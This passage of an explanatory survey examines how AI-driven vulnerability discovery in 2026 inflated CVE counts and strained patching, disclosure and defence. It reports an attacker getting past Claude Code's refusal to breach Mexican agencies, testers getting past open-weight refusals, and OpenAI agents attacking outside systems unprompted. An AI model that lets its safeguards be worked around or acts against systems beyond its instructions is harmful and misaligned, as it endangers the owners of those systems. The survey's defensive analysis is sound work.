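The share of records crediting AI stayed roughly the same as the monthly total quadrupled, which is harder to explain. If AI caused most of the surge and people credited it consistently, that share should have risen. Finders may have stopped mentioning AI once nearly everyone was using it. Or something else may have contributed to the surge, such as more people searching or issuers recording flaws they would once have left out. Nobody has measured how crediting habits changed.

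The totals also depend on how organisations count flaws. Lbath and colleagues attribute two thirds of the increase to six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Some of these catalogue flaws in other people's software, so their counts depend partly on how much cataloguing they choose to do. Some projects, such as curl, have raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, which tends to lower their counts. Sources can also differ on the total for the same month. Google's figure for January 2026 is 5,045, about 17% more than the survey's.

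A change in record-keeping probably can't explain the whole rise, because records increased for every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Without the six issuers, the increase is still about 16,700 records. The other issuers published at most 39,638 records in the same part of 2025, so their output must have grown by at least 42%, well above the earlier trend.

### Are the flaws running out?

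Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, found 13,000 vulnerabilities in about eight and a half years. The CVE list gained 50,000 more records in ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, nearly four times the OSS-Fuzz total. The two figures don't cover the same software, and many flaws that fuzzers found never got a CVE record. But even after fuzzing became common, it never produced a surge this large across so many products at once.

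Each project in OSS-Fuzz had its own small surge of discoveries, followed by a plateau. Some practitioners expect the same pattern for AI once it has searched existing code, while others doubt that fixing bugs one at a time will ever eliminate them. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario in which findings peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months, based partly on what happened after earlier fuzzing and audits. The peak comes from practitioners' guesses, so the scenario illustrates what a decline would look like but is not evidence that one is coming.

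The records show no sign so far that undiscovered flaws are running out. The monthly count was still rising in October, and severe old flaws were still turning up far more often than in 2025, though they should run out first if people are clearing a fixed stock. Curl seemed to have few flaws left in May, when Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability after other AI tools had searched the code, but the hundreds of reports came after that.

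The total number of flaws found can keep rising even when the programs already searched have few left. Suppose AI clears most of the flaws from 100 programs one month and from 200 new programs the next. The total would rise even though all 300 programs are nearly clean. The records therefore don't refute Chauvin's prediction that no later model would find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did in the code it reviewed. Testing that prediction would require searching the same code again with newer models and counting the additional flaws they find.

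### How steady progress can produce a sudden rise

AI models' ability to find flaws rose fairly steadily, but the number of published flaws jumped. This is most likely because searching with AI became cheap and precise enough to be worth the trouble for many people at about the same time.

Suppose a model suggests 100 flaws, 20 of them real, and an expert needs $600 worth of time to check each one. Checking them all costs $60,000, or $3,000 per real flaw. Now suppose an agent first tests each suggestion by trying to trigger the flaw, and that 90% of the real flaws pass the test but only 2% of the false ones do. The expert then receives about 20 reports, 18 of them real, and checking them costs about $650 per real flaw. The share of reports that are real has risen from 20% to 92%, even though the model's first guesses are no better. A software maker willing to pay up to $1,000 per real flaw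 would find the search worthwhile only after this change.

*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a defender's account of AI coding agents, calls this testing loop the "real step change". Without it, AI systems just overload the people who check reports. *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump* describes a similar change. In 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, and most of the reports were worthless. Later systems split the work into steps and let the model learn from the result of each one.

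Discoveries would jump only if many people had similar limits on what they would pay per flaw. If some software makers would pay $5,000 and others only $50, they would start searching at different times and the total would rise gradually. So the explanation has to be tested against what happened.

Precision, the share of reports that are confirmed, improved greatly. Lbath and colleagues put it at about 5% for curl in 2025 and 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library, in 2026. Those are different projects, so the gap alone doesn't measure progress. But curl's maintainer, who had found most AI-written reports invalid in 2025, was describing a high volume of good ones by October 2026.

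Costs seem to have fallen too. The seven finalists in DARPA's August 2025 contest spent an average of about $51,000 on computing and models. The survey cites a June 2026 account of reproducing the contest's top results for $600 with publicly available models. The later team had an easier task, because the finalists had to build systems that would work unattended on unfamiliar code, but that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly 85-fold difference.

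The timing is also consistent with wider access causing the rise. AI had expert precision in August 2025, but this had no visible effect on the CVE list while few people had access to it. The number of CVEs rose sharply in the spring and summer of 2026, when unattended expert-level discovery became available to anyone. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in April, so the timing can't separate the effect of wider access from that of a better model.

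Lbath and colleagues found that vulnerability records naming a finder credited 2.6 times as many people and organisations as a year earlier. There were only 2.1 times as many such records, so the number per finder fell by about a fifth. It should have risen if better tools had gone only to established researchers. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen every year since 2022. This is what one would expect if people who previously couldn't find vulnerabilities had suddenly become able to, though some of these newcomers may be old finders under new names, and fewer than half of all records name anyone.

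Newcomers were only part of the surge. Records that makers issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after never rising more than 1.3-fold in a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from outside issuers, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Makers had always had access to their code but had lacked enough expert time to search it, so access can't explain the change. They can also check a report with less effort than an outsider can, because they know which parts of a program an attacker can reach. A search is therefore worthwhile for them even when a larger share of its reports are false.

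If this explanation is right, the number of findings could keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many software makers have yet to start searching. It would then level off as the last of them started. If better models are the main cause, each major release should reveal new flaws in programs that people have already searched thoroughly with the previous model.

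## Can flaws be fixed as fast as they are found?

So far, whether fixes keep up with discoveries depends mostly on who has to write them. Companies that search their own code with AI have released several times as many fixes as before, while outside maintainers who receive reports in bulk have left most of those reports open. Someone has to check each report, then write, test and release a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up the search much more than any of these steps.

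### Checking the reports

Delays can begin before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this process. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms can't report them fast enough.

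By late May the firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones, so they have checked at most about 28 flaws a day since then. At that pace, they would need almost three years to get through the suspected flaws still unchecked and unsent, even if the models found no more.

Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw after they receive the report, but someone else may find it before the report arrives. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company he works for, also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. An attacker could also have found these flaws while they were waiting to be reported.

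Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. It had sent nearly 5,000 by 8 October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves maintainers to do the checking, and Claude's severity ratings do little to help them decide what to read first. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly.

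Some projects have responded by no longer keeping some bug reports secret. Since 26 October, curl has accepted only public reports of low- and medium-severity flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Glasswing*). Linux's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public.

### Counting Anthropic's fixes

Anthropic is the source of two different counts of fixed flaws for 2 November, 629 and 217. The higher count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The lower one includes only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the results look like "a staggering failure", using the lower count.

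Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629. The remaining 412 are probably flaws that maintainers have fixed but that Anthropic isn't yet ready to describe. The ledger hides a project's name until the disclosure period ends. Garrity could sort the fixed entries by project in September, so the disclosure period for those entries had apparently ended by then.

The May figures in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The September figures come from Garrity.

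| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, by Anthropic's summary | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| 8 September | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May but down from about 18% in September. The share probably fell because reports more than doubled in eight weeks, which left little time to fix the new ones. VulnCheck gives a much lower rate, 0.6%, because it divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 suspected flaws, including those that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix.

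The totals can also go down. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell from October to November because many turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings.

### Which reports lead to fixes?

Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by how many of their reports led to fixes. In the table, "curated" means the finder sent a limited number of selected reports. Syzbot is an automated system that fuzzes Linux, and Patch the Planet is a programme by the security company Trail of Bits.

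| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the developers' own work | 23,907 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| Syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
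| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes' reports differ in age, severity and accuracy, so the way a report arrives can't explain the whole gap. Many of Anthropic's direct reports were probably only weeks old, and some were false.

False reports only partly explain why flaws go unfixed. Syzbot reports crashes that a machine has observed, yet three quarters of them went unfixed for 90 days. Flaws that an outside firm had confirmed for Anthropic were fixed no more often. OSS-Fuzz is as automatic as syzbot, but developers fixed far more of the flaws it reported, perhaps because they had signed up for the reports and had already prepared their software for testing.

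### How long a fix takes

When software makers do fix a flaw, they take about as long as they did ten years ago. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme that gives makers 120 days to release a fix. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days.

This is weaker evidence that makers are keeping up than it seems. The median counts only flaws that makers fixed, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The median is also close to the 120-day deadline every year, so makers may be timing their fixes to meet it. In the latest quarter the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only 28 fixes over six weeks.

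As flaws are found faster, more of them will be waiting for a fix at any one time, even if the time to fix stays the same. If every flaw in the public CVE list took 100 days to fix, about 14,000 would be waiting at once at January's rate of 4,302 new records a month, and about 55,000 at October's rate of 16,949.

Google's Chrome browser shows that a well-staffed team can fix flaws faster. Its developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system, they took only 16 to 26 days. Those reports may include better demonstrations or describe more urgent flaws, but nobody has tested either explanation.

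### Microsoft's backlog

In mid-May, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss what Mythos Preview had found in the company's products. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, saw a recording of the meeting. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, which businesses and governments use to share documents. It was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager described the effort to catch up as "a mad dash". About 50 employees had access to the model. Staff were working towards 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to have similar tools.

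The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then move on to about 300 moderate ones. An important bug found in April would wait about four months before anyone began to fix it. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits, also came out in August, so under this plan many important bugs would still have been unfixed when anyone could download a comparable model. One employee hoped that attackers would lack the source code, but colleagues replied that parts of it had leaked over the years.

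Microsoft released fixes for more than 200 flaws in June, which experts called a record. In July it released fixes for 622, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Only seven of the July flaws were of low or moderate severity.

Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that this order of priorities may rank minor flaws too low, because an attacker can link four of them into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it had long considered such combinations. Nguyen's concern is reasonable. Mythos Preview's Linux exploits each linked two to four flaws, and hackers were already using one of the seven minor flaws that Microsoft fixed in July.

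The monthly counts show that Microsoft is fixing more flaws, but not whether its backlog is shrinking. The company wouldn't say how many bugs it had fixed since the meeting, and it expected the volume to stay high for some time. Other companies are also releasing more fixes. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. But Linus Torvalds, the lead developer of Linux, saw signs in November that its surge in patches had peaked.

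### When hurried fixes break things

A fix changes how a program behaves, and other software may depend on the old behaviour. Organisations therefore test patches before installing them, which leaves the flaw open for longer. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

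The warnings followed a run of failures between 12 and 17 November that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple's online services and a classified NSA network, among others. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the United States, in the longest such stop since the September 2001 attacks, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026).

Officials and bankers blamed recent US tech outages on hurried patching (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026; Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). But Hochstein (*Incidents in the news*, 2026) reviewed nine of the incidents and found explicit reports of patching work behind only one, the NSA's. The other organisations gave ordinary explanations, such as a router problem or a software release.

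A software release can contain a hurried security fix, so the ordinary explanations don't rule out the officials' account. But big systems also fail without hurried fixes, and a bank under pressure to patch quickly has a reason to blame its outages on that pressure. Patching probably caused the NSA outage and may have caused some of the others.

More patches should cause more breakages even if nobody gets careless. In one study of automatic security updates to the outside code that open-source projects rely on, about 3% of updates stopped the project from building. At that rate, going from 200 updates a month to 600 would raise the number of failed builds from about six to 18. Developers usually catch a failed build before it reaches users, so these figures are only a rough guide to outages.

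### From release to installation

Lbath and colleagues think installing fixes may now be the most important delay. They cite a report by the telecoms company Verizon that found organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, which are the most urgent to fix. Installation also takes labour. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

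Suppose someone reports the overflow in the toy message program on 1 January. If the maker takes 100 days to fix it, the update comes out around 11 April. Businesses can take six months or more to update 90% of their machines, so a tenth could still be vulnerable in mid-October. If AI had cut the search from a month to an evening, the flaw would have been found sooner, but fixing it and updating the machines would still have taken nine months.

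Automatic updates speed up patching, but less than one might expect. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, it took 27 days to patch half the machines when programs updated silently, compared with 41 days when programs relied on the user. Some devices never get updates, and in the overlap model these devices keep the danger high no matter how many flaws defenders find.

### How a fix gives the flaw away

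When a maker releases a fix, attackers can see what changed. In the toy program, anyone who spots the new length check knows that the old version had none. With a commercial program, the attacker has to compare processor instructions instead of source code, which takes more skill. With open-source software, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users.

Specialists have made this comparison for years, but it used to take so long that many users could update first. Models have shortened the work. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mythos Preview turned public patches into exploits for browser engines within hours. In another, GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Both were research demonstrations, and attackers don't seem to have sped up to match so far.

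If an exploit takes a day to build and half the machines take 27 days to update, those machines are exposed for almost a month after a fix comes out. Before AI, an attacker might have needed three weeks, which would have left them exposed for about a week. Each fix that software makers publish also gives attackers another hint. Releasing fixes less often would give fewer hints but leave the flaws open for longer. It might be better to install a fix on users' machines before publishing its source code, but Lbath and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

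### Can AI write the fixes?

The best AI systems test the patches they write. Google's CodeMender, which produced the 72 open-source fixes, checks whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and forwards only those that do. Partners withdrew 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, or about one in 190.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, reported much less encouraging results in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying how much the models could explore and how accurate their instructions were. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate.

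The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code. For example, if the toy program copied messages in two places, a model might add the length check to only one. Other patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, or to add or hide vulnerabilities, than to fix them.

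Six hard cases are not enough to support such a broad conclusion, and the Defense Factory's figure suggests that AI does better in ordinary use. But a withdrawal rate can be low even when patches are incomplete, if nobody has noticed the problem, whereas the 1Password researchers looked for incomplete patches.

Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. They also report that maintainers merged every patch that PortGPT, a research agent, submitted to adapt existing fixes to older versions of Linux. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and a newer OpenAI model fixed 81% to 84%, and an open-weight model fixed 80%.

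A second model can improve these results by checking the patches. In one test, a model's verdicts on patches agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, 80 of them correct, and the checker correctly judges 85% of the good patches and 85% of the bad ones. It accepts 68 good patches and 3 bad ones, so 96% of the accepted patches are correct, up from 80% before checking. It also rejects 12 good patches, which someone would have to reinstate or rewrite. The gain would be smaller if the two models tended to miss the same problems.

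A good patch saves an outside maintainer much of the work, but the maintainer still has to review it. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI to find flaws send only confirmed reports and include a proposed fix. They also think funders should now spend more on review and patches than on further searching.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies as strong, moderate or weak. A strong grade requires evidence that the remedy improved security in real use, confirmed by a second organisation or several years of data. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software from someone other than the company selling the remedy. They graded the rest weak. The table gives some of the grades.

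| Remedy | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | Moderate | Tailoring Linux to its task removed 50% to 85% of the exposed code |
| Separating a program into compartments | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
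| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines patched in 27 days instead of 41 |
| Makers scanning their own code | Moderate | Three makers released many times more fixes |
| AI patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69% of one programme's patches |
| Isolating devices that can't be updated | Weak | No measurement |

Memory-safe languages stop a program from writing outside the space set aside for its data, so they would have prevented the toy overflow. Android's figures are shares, so a rise in other kinds of flaw could explain part of the drop, but a drop this large over six years is hard to explain that way alone. The evidence is mostly about new code, though, and AI is finding many flaws in old code. Models can translate old programs into safer languages, but published attempts have covered only a few thousand lines at a time.

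Removing code and building compartments can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker can't exploit a function that is no longer there. One company used a model to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that strangers could reach before logging in. Chrome runs each website in a separate process, so a page that takes over its own process still can't easily read data from another site.

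Software makers that scan their own code avoid many of the delays in disclosure, because the people who find a flaw can also fix it, sometimes before release. But the evidence for this scanning is a count of fixes, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. None of the 15 remedies has a published test against attackers who use AI.

Owners of devices that can't be updated have the fewest options for protecting them. Government guidance recommends isolating these devices, for example by keeping a hospital's old equipment on a separate network, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

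## What would make automated discovery catastrophic, and has it happened?

No attack so far has been the catastrophe that some specialists fear from automated discovery, in which attackers would disable many essential systems, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, at about the same time and faster than their owners could restore them. If specialists can restore 25 hospitals a week, few are out of action at once when attackers disable 20 a week, but the number grows by 175 every week when attackers disable 200.

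WannaCry and NotPetya together did more than $10 billion of damage, but both spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A catastrophe would probably take several outbreaks of that size at once, through flaws that had no patch yet.

For automated discovery to be catastrophic, attackers would need AI about as good as the defenders' at about the same time, and it would have to find flaws, write exploits and carry out break-ins. Many important systems would have to share the vulnerable software, and repairs would have to be slow. Someone with these abilities would also have to want mass damage. Repairs are already slow, and the evidence on the other conditions is mixed.

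### How long did restricted release keep attackers behind?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 so that defenders could use it first. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought the model so capable that it delayed the public release by two weeks to let selected security partners test it first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that anyone could then download the model under an open licence. GLM-5.3 scored 12% on Anthropic's browser-exploit test and Mythos Preview scored 14%, a difference small enough to be chance.

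Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to 14 months, depending on the comparison. Most of the figures below come from Lbath and colleagues. The four-to-seven-month range comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| From Mythos Preview's release to partners until GLM-5.3's release | 4 months |
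| Results in AISI's own hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First documented unattended discovery on real software, mostly right | About 10 months |
| First documented unattended discovery on real software, as precise as an expert | About 14 months |

The two longest delays are upper limits. The gap also seems to be closing, since AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

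Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't watch how they use it, ban them or take it back. Built-in refusals hardly slowed AISI's testers, who tried again a few times when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task.

Four or five months is short compared with the time repairs take. If a software maker learned of a flaw on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and took 100 days to fix it, the fix would have come out in mid-July. GLM-5.3 was available to everyone about six weeks later, when many businesses would still have been installing the update.

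The head start also covered only some software. The day after the announcement, Rob Joyce, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, objected in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that Project Glasswing would harden a handful of platforms and leave out industrial controllers, city governments' systems and old business software. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects went further, but it didn't reach most of the systems he listed. Joyce expected adversaries to have the same ability in six to 18 months. Judging by the browser test, a model with close to that ability was available for them to download in under five months.

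Attackers can sometimes get access to restricted or monitored models too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers using the best commercial models anonymously through resellers and automatically created accounts. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to secure their systems instead. That is probably right as a long-term policy. But delaying their access by even a few months helps if defenders use the time, as Microsoft did when it rushed to fix its most serious SharePoint bugs before others had similar tools.

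### What a beginner can do

First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026's CVE records. One newcomer that year was Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, who describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* finding a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. One model suggested searching add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites, and explained which parts of the code to look at. Otto followed the instructions without knowing what many of the terms meant. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites use, and a security company confirmed it within 24 hours of receiving the report.

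CyberScoop, which published the account, calls the flaw critical in its summary, but an attacker can exploit it only by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a command. A stranger therefore can't use it to take over 40,000 sites at will. A beginner who wanted to do harm would still have to write a working attack, find administrators to trick and make use of the sites afterwards.

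### Why cheap break-ins favour attackers

AI can do more and more of that work. Chauvin distinguishes writing an exploit, which attackers can do on their own computers, from breaking into a live network, where they have to respond to whatever they find.

Automated exploit writing gives defenders some benefit. A maintainer who receives a working exploit with a report can see at once that the flaw is real, and a company with tens of thousands of unfixed flaws can see which are most urgent. Chauvin argues that the rest of the benefit goes to attackers, who have left most critical flaws unused for lack of time. He thinks automated break-ins favour attackers even more strongly. Defenders could use them to test their own networks, as companies already pay specialists to do, but the small organisations that most need such a test are unlikely to order one.

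Chauvin worries most about those small organisations. Suppose a criminal gang has 2,000 hours of skilled labour a year. Breaking into a large company takes 200 hours and earns a $500,000 ransom, so the gang can attack ten companies and make $5 million. Breaking into a dental practice takes 20 hours and earns $5,000. The gang could attack 100 practices, but it would make only $500,000, so it leaves them alone.

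Now suppose an agent can attack a dental practice for $50 in computing and 12 minutes of a person's time. The gang can attack 10,000 practices a year. If only one attempt in ten works, it makes $5 million and spends $500,000 on computing, so attacking dental practices is nearly as profitable as attacking large companies. The practices had been safe because no expert had time to attack them, which had also protected the neglected software the Ptaceks described.

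The computing cost in this example is realistic, but the success rate may not be. AISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A long attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46. The model completed about 11 steps before it stalled, even though nobody was defending the network.

Chauvin also expects criminals to put AI agents inside malicious programs, which could then adapt to each computer they reach and write a convincing message to everyone in the victim's address book. He thinks AI-run break-ins could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, though he doesn't show how he arrived at that estimate. He also thinks these break-ins may remain a problem long after there are few software flaws left to find.

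Joshua Saxe reaches a similar view in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* by looking at how criminals work. No single task holds most of them back, so a model brilliant at finding flaws may matter less to them than a decent one that helps with every stage of an attack. An open-weight model suits them because they can run it on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them.

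### What still holds attackers back

In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze (2026) argues that most criminals don't need new flaws because they can buy a stolen password, trick an employee or use an old flaw that the victim never fixed. A vulnerability matters only if attackers can reach it and find it worthwhile to do so. Many flaws are useful only to someone already inside the computer, and getting inside may require getting past email filters, login checks and software that detects intruders. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) similarly found from Microsoft's data that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws.

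*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds figures to this argument. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions involved no malicious software, and weaknesses in logins and identity checks played a part in almost 90% of those that Palo Alto Networks investigated. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to notice its mistakes but have lacked the labour for large-scale attacks. Less skilled criminals often miss them. For example, two kinds of ransomware had the same encryption flaw because both came from one AI tool's templates.

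In the case CSIS considers most typical, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Claude Code refused to help scout the targets, but within 40 minutes the attacker got around the refusal and began the live attack. CSIS stresses that the attacker directed every stage, which is evidence against the idea that AI already attacks on its own. The case still supports Chauvin's point about labour, since one person searched hundreds of servers.

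The 82% figure is also better evidence about the role of software flaws than about the role of AI. Agents can write the emails that trick employees, and Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written ones. So Elze and CSIS give good reasons to doubt that a surge of zero-days will be the main danger, but weaker reasons to expect that criminals will keep ignoring targets such as dental practices.

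The need for profit or secrecy also limits attackers. A gang with a thousand small victims has to negotiate with each of them and launder a thousand payments. Spies want to stay hidden, but an attack on thousands of networks quickly leads to a fix and an investigation.

Elze also points out that attackers have had cheap, automated exploits before. People with little skill could once rent Blackhole, a kit of ready-made browser exploits. The business shrank when browser makers removed the add-ons that such kits attacked, including Java and Flash. Elze expects a similar adjustment to AI. But removing Flash took years, and a hospital can't replace its equipment much faster.

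### One flaw in many products

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, gave attackers a chance to strike very widely. *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article on the security news site The Hacker News, reports that both scored 9.2 out of ten for severity. They let a stranger run commands on a server, and word of them leaked before a fix was ready. Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties had reported the same PHP flaw, apparently one of these two, within six weeks.

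*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Even so, attempts went on for more than a week before researchers confirmed a success, on a decoy server, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026). The flaws were obviously dangerous, but a reliable exploit was evidently hard to write.

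The danger extended beyond websites because other products also contain PHP. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) describes attacks on firewalls.

The security company Dream traced one campaign against firewalls from an unnamed maker to a group with suspected links to China. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

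| Stage | Devices |
|---|---|
| Firewalls with control pages open to the internet | About 19,000 |
| Firewalls that revealed which version they ran | About 5,000 |
| Those in four chosen countries with a suitable version | 240 |
| Servers the attackers fully controlled | 25 |

Three of the 25 belonged to a network linked to the US government. The attackers had Claude Code on their machines, and an AI hacking platform set up to use Chinese models. The style of their nearly 40 scripts suggests that AI helped write them. A program then attacked the 240 targets automatically.

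This campaign combined shared software, slow updates and AI help, yet it compromised 25 servers instead of thousands. One reason is that products with the same component aren't identical, and the exploit was for firewalls with one version of PHP and a particular memory setting. The attackers also excluded every firewall outside the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which people who wanted mass damage would have had no reason to do.

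### Does anyone want mass damage?

Some attackers do want to hit as many victims as possible. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed AI had helped develop. Several well-known criminals working together planned to use it on a large scale. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker skip the second step of logging in, such as a code sent to a phone, though the attacker still needed a valid password.

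Google has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its published evidence is the style of the exploit, which had a textbook layout, tutorial-like comments, and a made-up severity score. That is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. The flaw does fit what models are good at, because it was a mistaken exception that a programmer had written into the login rules, and using it caused no crash.

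Google warned the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered it. The attack could therefore have failed even without Google's warning. It also required passwords, so it would have been smaller than WannaCry.

States are building the means for larger attacks. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits, which gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could have managed by hand. North Korea is the suspected source of WannaCry, so it may be less reluctant than other states to cause widespread damage.

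AI agents might cause mass damage even if no person wants it. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI attacked outside systems without anyone telling them to.

### How often, and how fast, attackers strike

If AI had already set off a wave of attacks, the number of flaws under attack should have risen sharply. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly found to be under attack with the number of new CVE records. This ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's CVE records passed 100,000.

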